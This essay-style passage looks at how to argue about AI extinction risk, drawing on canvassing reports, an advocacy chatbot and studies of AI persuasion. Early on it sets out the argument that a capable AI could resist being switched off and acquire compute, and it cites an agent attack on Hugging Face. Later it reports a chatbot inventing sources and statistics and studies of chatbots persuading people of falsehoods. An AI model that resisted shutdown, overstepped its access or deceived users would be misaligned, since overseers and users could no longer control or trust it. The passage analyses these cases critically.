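People and animals try to stay alive because evolution favoured those that did. AI systems weren't bred that way, so a sceptic can fairly say that they have no fear of death and no greed, and that anyone who expects them to seize power is attributing human motives to a machine. A satnav, for example, has a destination but doesn't resist being switched off.

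Wilson replies that an AI system can do harm without wanting anything in the human sense, because some steps are useful for almost any goal. A chess program feels nothing about its opponent's queen but captures it because that helps it win. A very capable system designing a nuclear power plant could do it better with more computing power, and couldn't finish if somebody switched it off. It might therefore try to get more computing power and avoid being switched off, even though it didn't care about its own survival.

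This reply answers the objection as most people state it, since it shows that harm doesn't require feelings. It doesn't answer the satnav example, because to resist being switched off, a system would have to foresee it, have some way of preventing it, and put finishing the job ahead of obeying its operators. The reply explains why such a system would be dangerous but not why anyone would build one. When Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, those who rejected the argument most often said that developers wouldn't give a system goals that led to this, or that people would supervise it.

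At that point the speaker needs evidence about how real systems behave. There was little of it in 2022. Now the speaker can point to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which the listener can accept as evidence without believing that the agents felt anything. The listener may still blame OpenAI's instructions, but that objection is narrower than the original one.

Wilson's impression was that people are sceptical because they don't understand the risks, not because they disagree. That may be true of Wilson's friends and family, but the forecasters could explain the case for worry and still put the chance at about one in a thousand.

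### On the doorstep

*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a volunteer's account of canvassing for Alex Bores, a candidate in a 2026 Democratic primary in New York City. The volunteer had done about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020, usually by finding out what voters cared about and connecting it to the candidate. This time, the volunteer reports, about 90% of voters had the full conversation about AI on the volunteer's terms. The volunteer told them that "we could lose control over it" and that AI companies don't understand how their systems work, then described Bores as someone who would hold companies accountable for mass harm. The volunteer avoided saying that everyone would soon die, because that would only discourage people.

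The canvasser counted four to eight conversations an hour as persuasive, meaning that the voter took a leaflet or left their details and, by the canvasser's guess, became at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. This measures support for a candidate rather than worry about AI, and the canvasser was judging their own success. Many of the voters had already stopped to read a flyer, and the canvasser thought the results applied mainly to people with degrees. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, an account of a door-to-door survey in New York and New Jersey, notes that its sample was also biased because it left out apartment buildings, where a great many New Yorkers live.

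A commenter on the canvasser's account argued that most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it, so a voter who agrees that "we" could lose control may mean that ordinary people will have no say, rather than that nobody will be able to control the system. A government could address the first concern by taking over AI or breaking up the few companies that control it, but changing the owner won't help if nobody can control the system.

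Another commenter compared this to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are worried about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The astronomers are worried that people keep believing in the spaceships. Someone replied that political allies don't have to agree about aliens, as long as both want better telescopes. That is a reasonable defence when the aim is to elect Bores, but not if somebody then cites the conversations as evidence that voters fear an AI takeover. Not everyone misunderstands the phrase. One contributor said that people usually ask whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, though they take the question about jobs more seriously.

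Canvassers could settle much of this by also asking voters, "What do you think losing control would look like?" Voters who describe a boss using AI to watch them have agreed to something different from what the canvasser meant.

### Advice from people who have tried it

People who write about AI risk on internet forums often give advice about these conversations based on experience, but hardly any report how many people they talked to or what those people thought a month later.

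One writer, who has discussed AI risk with people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, recommends listening for the information a person is missing, which their questions usually reveal. The speaker can then supply it without going through the whole argument. Others recommend motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the speaker asks about someone's beliefs and listens before questioning any of them.

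A newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, said they had looked up existential risk from AI and found the paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. The newcomer thought it was stupid and stopped reading without weighing the argument. A blog post later persuaded them to reconsider. It left out self-replicating nanotechnology and AI that rapidly improves itself, and started from things most people already believe, such as that computers are fast, remember a great deal and can beat the best humans at chess.

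The blogger agreed that an argument's premises have to be more plausible than its conclusion, or people have no reason to follow it. But milder premises support a milder conclusion. They may show that AI risk deserves attention, but not that extinction is likely. Anyone arguing for that will eventually have to introduce the stranger ideas. Another forum user replied that they rarely saw people use the paperclip scenario in outreach anyway.

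A member of the public may need to hear why anyone thinks AI could be dangerous, while a machine-learning researcher may respond better to an engineering problem, such as how to check the work of a system that is better at the task than its supervisor. According to Field, machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophical arguments. Those whom Gates interviewed who were interested in safety work wanted concrete problems that suited their skills. Many other interviewees assumed that somebody else was already dealing with safety. An engineering problem may interest researchers without changing how likely they think extinction is, so a speaker should be clear about whether the aim is to interest them in the work or to change their view of the risk.

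### A chatbot that argues for AI risk

Some campaigners built a chatbot to talk to strangers about AI risk, because few people have time to talk to thousands of them. Visitors give their age and profession, then type a question or their reason for thinking that AI won't kill everyone, and the chatbot answers it. The campaigners also buy advertisements to attract people who have doubts. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, they said that about a third of the chatbot's answers were basically perfect.

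One user checked the chatbot's sources and found that none of the links in one answer worked, and that it had attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither. The user called it a "lying propaganda bot". Its developers replied that the website warned about invented links, that most conversations were about arguments rather than surveys, and that the chatbot had told the same user that most machine-learning researchers don't expect AI to kill everyone.

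The developers have a point about what most of the conversations cover, but a visitor who doesn't check the links can't tell an invented statistic from a real one. When the user asked why anyone should trust the chatbot over the experts who disagreed with it, it replied that most of those experts hadn't studied the core arguments. That may be true of many, but the chatbot could dismiss almost any dissenting expert the same way.

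Other users found that the chatbot focused more on persuading them than on listening. It answered short questions with very long replies. One user told it that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, which was still a very bad idea, but the chatbot kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded.

The campaigners ask visitors to rate answers on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". Some of the lowest ratings came from people who already agreed and so had no need to change their minds. The visitors who leave a rating also may not be typical. One reader suggested asking people to list the most likely causes of human extinction before and after the conversation, as the Existential Risk Observatory had done with news coverage.

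Another asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines were dangerous. The developers said the method worked only if the chatbot was right, because it used valid arguments. But they also kept its instructions private, partly because someone could change them to make the chatbot argue for anything. If that is a real danger, the method can work even when the chatbot is wrong.

### What experiments on AI persuasion found

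Larger experiments show that chatbots can be very persuasive, although none was about AI risk. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of British policy issues, AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Most of the advantage seems to have come from how much the AI systems wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

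These results give little support to the advice about listening. In most conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, though the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't a proper test. One possible reason volume matters is that someone who makes 37 claims is likely to hit on one the listener cares about. A person can't talk that fast and may have to find the right claim by asking.

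An AI system's persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on people knowing that it is a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* reports that, in an experiment with 955 people, the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally well whether or not people thought they were talking to a human expert.

All of these participants had agreed to take part in a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for their own everyday purposes. For eight weeks, some voters had a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their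 view.

The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention a basic income, and the share reached 60% only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version.

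Lack of opportunity is only part of the explanation. On the broader measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Even if all of it came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them would average only about 0.06, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A passing remark seems to have much less effect than a conversation about the subject.

A campaigner is unlikely to get 21 points from the general public either. If one person in twenty agreed to such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 1 point. Velez and colleagues also measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of their own effect had gone within months. Conspiracy beliefs seem to be different. *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that the effect of discussing them with a chatbot had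 lasted two months. People may keep a factual correction longer than a new opinion about policy, or two months may have been too soon to see the decline. It is hard to say which result is the better guide to changes in people's estimates of AI risk, because a risk estimate is a belief about facts, but nobody can yet show that a particular estimate is wrong.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a conversation about existential risk from AI and surveyed them again later. The Gates interviews come closest. Five to six months after them, 51% of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, an unusually high rate. It also reports tentative evidence that the interviews had more lasting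 effects on people who were new to the subject.

But the interviews had no control group and relied on people's own reports of change. Someone who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs could also have become less worried. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, with people who build AI for a living, so they are weak evidence of how Colin would respond to a conversation now.

### Whether it would work for a false claim

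One way to judge a method of persuasion is to ask whether it works just as well for false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The table shows how far their belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued, on a 100-point scale.

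| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard version | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 points | 11.2 points |

When it wasn't instructed to be accurate, the chatbot was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and people thought its arguments were better when it was spreading them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart. Listeners therefore can't rely on their own sense that an argument is good.

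The instruction to be accurate made a large difference. Suppose half the claims a chatbot argues for are true. If, without the instruction, it persuades 12 listeners in 100 whether or not a claim is true, someone it persuades has a 50% chance of being right. If, with the instruction, it persuades 11 in 100 when the claim is true and 5 in 100 when it is false, that chance rises to 11 in 16, or about 69%, which is still too low to justify believing whatever the chatbot says. These numbers are invented, but their proportions are close to those in the table.

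Costello and colleagues point out that a chatbot can mislead people with accurate statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This can easily happen in conversations about AI too. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average estimate of the risk was about 16% and the median was 5%, so a speaker could truthfully quote the average to alarm people or the median to reassure them.

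Nobody knows the true risk from AI, so researchers can't sort arguments about it into true and false as they can with conspiracy theories. They could still have one chatbot argue that AI might cause extinction and another, with the same instructions about accuracy, argue that it almost certainly won't. A user of the AI-risk chatbot suggested a similar comparison. If both shifted people's views by the same amount, the first chatbot's success would be better evidence that chatbots are persuasive than that AI is dangerous.

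*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a different standard, comparing how people's views change after talking to a chatbot with how views changed in Deliberative Polls, where members of the public discuss an issue after reading balanced material. By that standard, a conversation about AI risk would be fair if it moved people in roughly the direction they would have gone after hearing both sides. Half of the benchmark's topics concern relations between people and chatbots, which is a separate question from extinction.

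A fair method should also work when the listener knows what the speaker is trying to do. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the earlier work on conspiracy theories, told Nieman Lab that warning people that the chatbot would try to change their minds had not made it less effective. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning beforehand helped people resist. The wording of the warnings may explain the difference, or people may resist political arguments more readily than corrections of fact. Someone talking to a neighbour about AI can be open about their aim in one sentence, such as "I'm worried about this, and I'd like you to be too". If the argument stops working once the neighbour has heard that, something other than the argument was probably persuading them.
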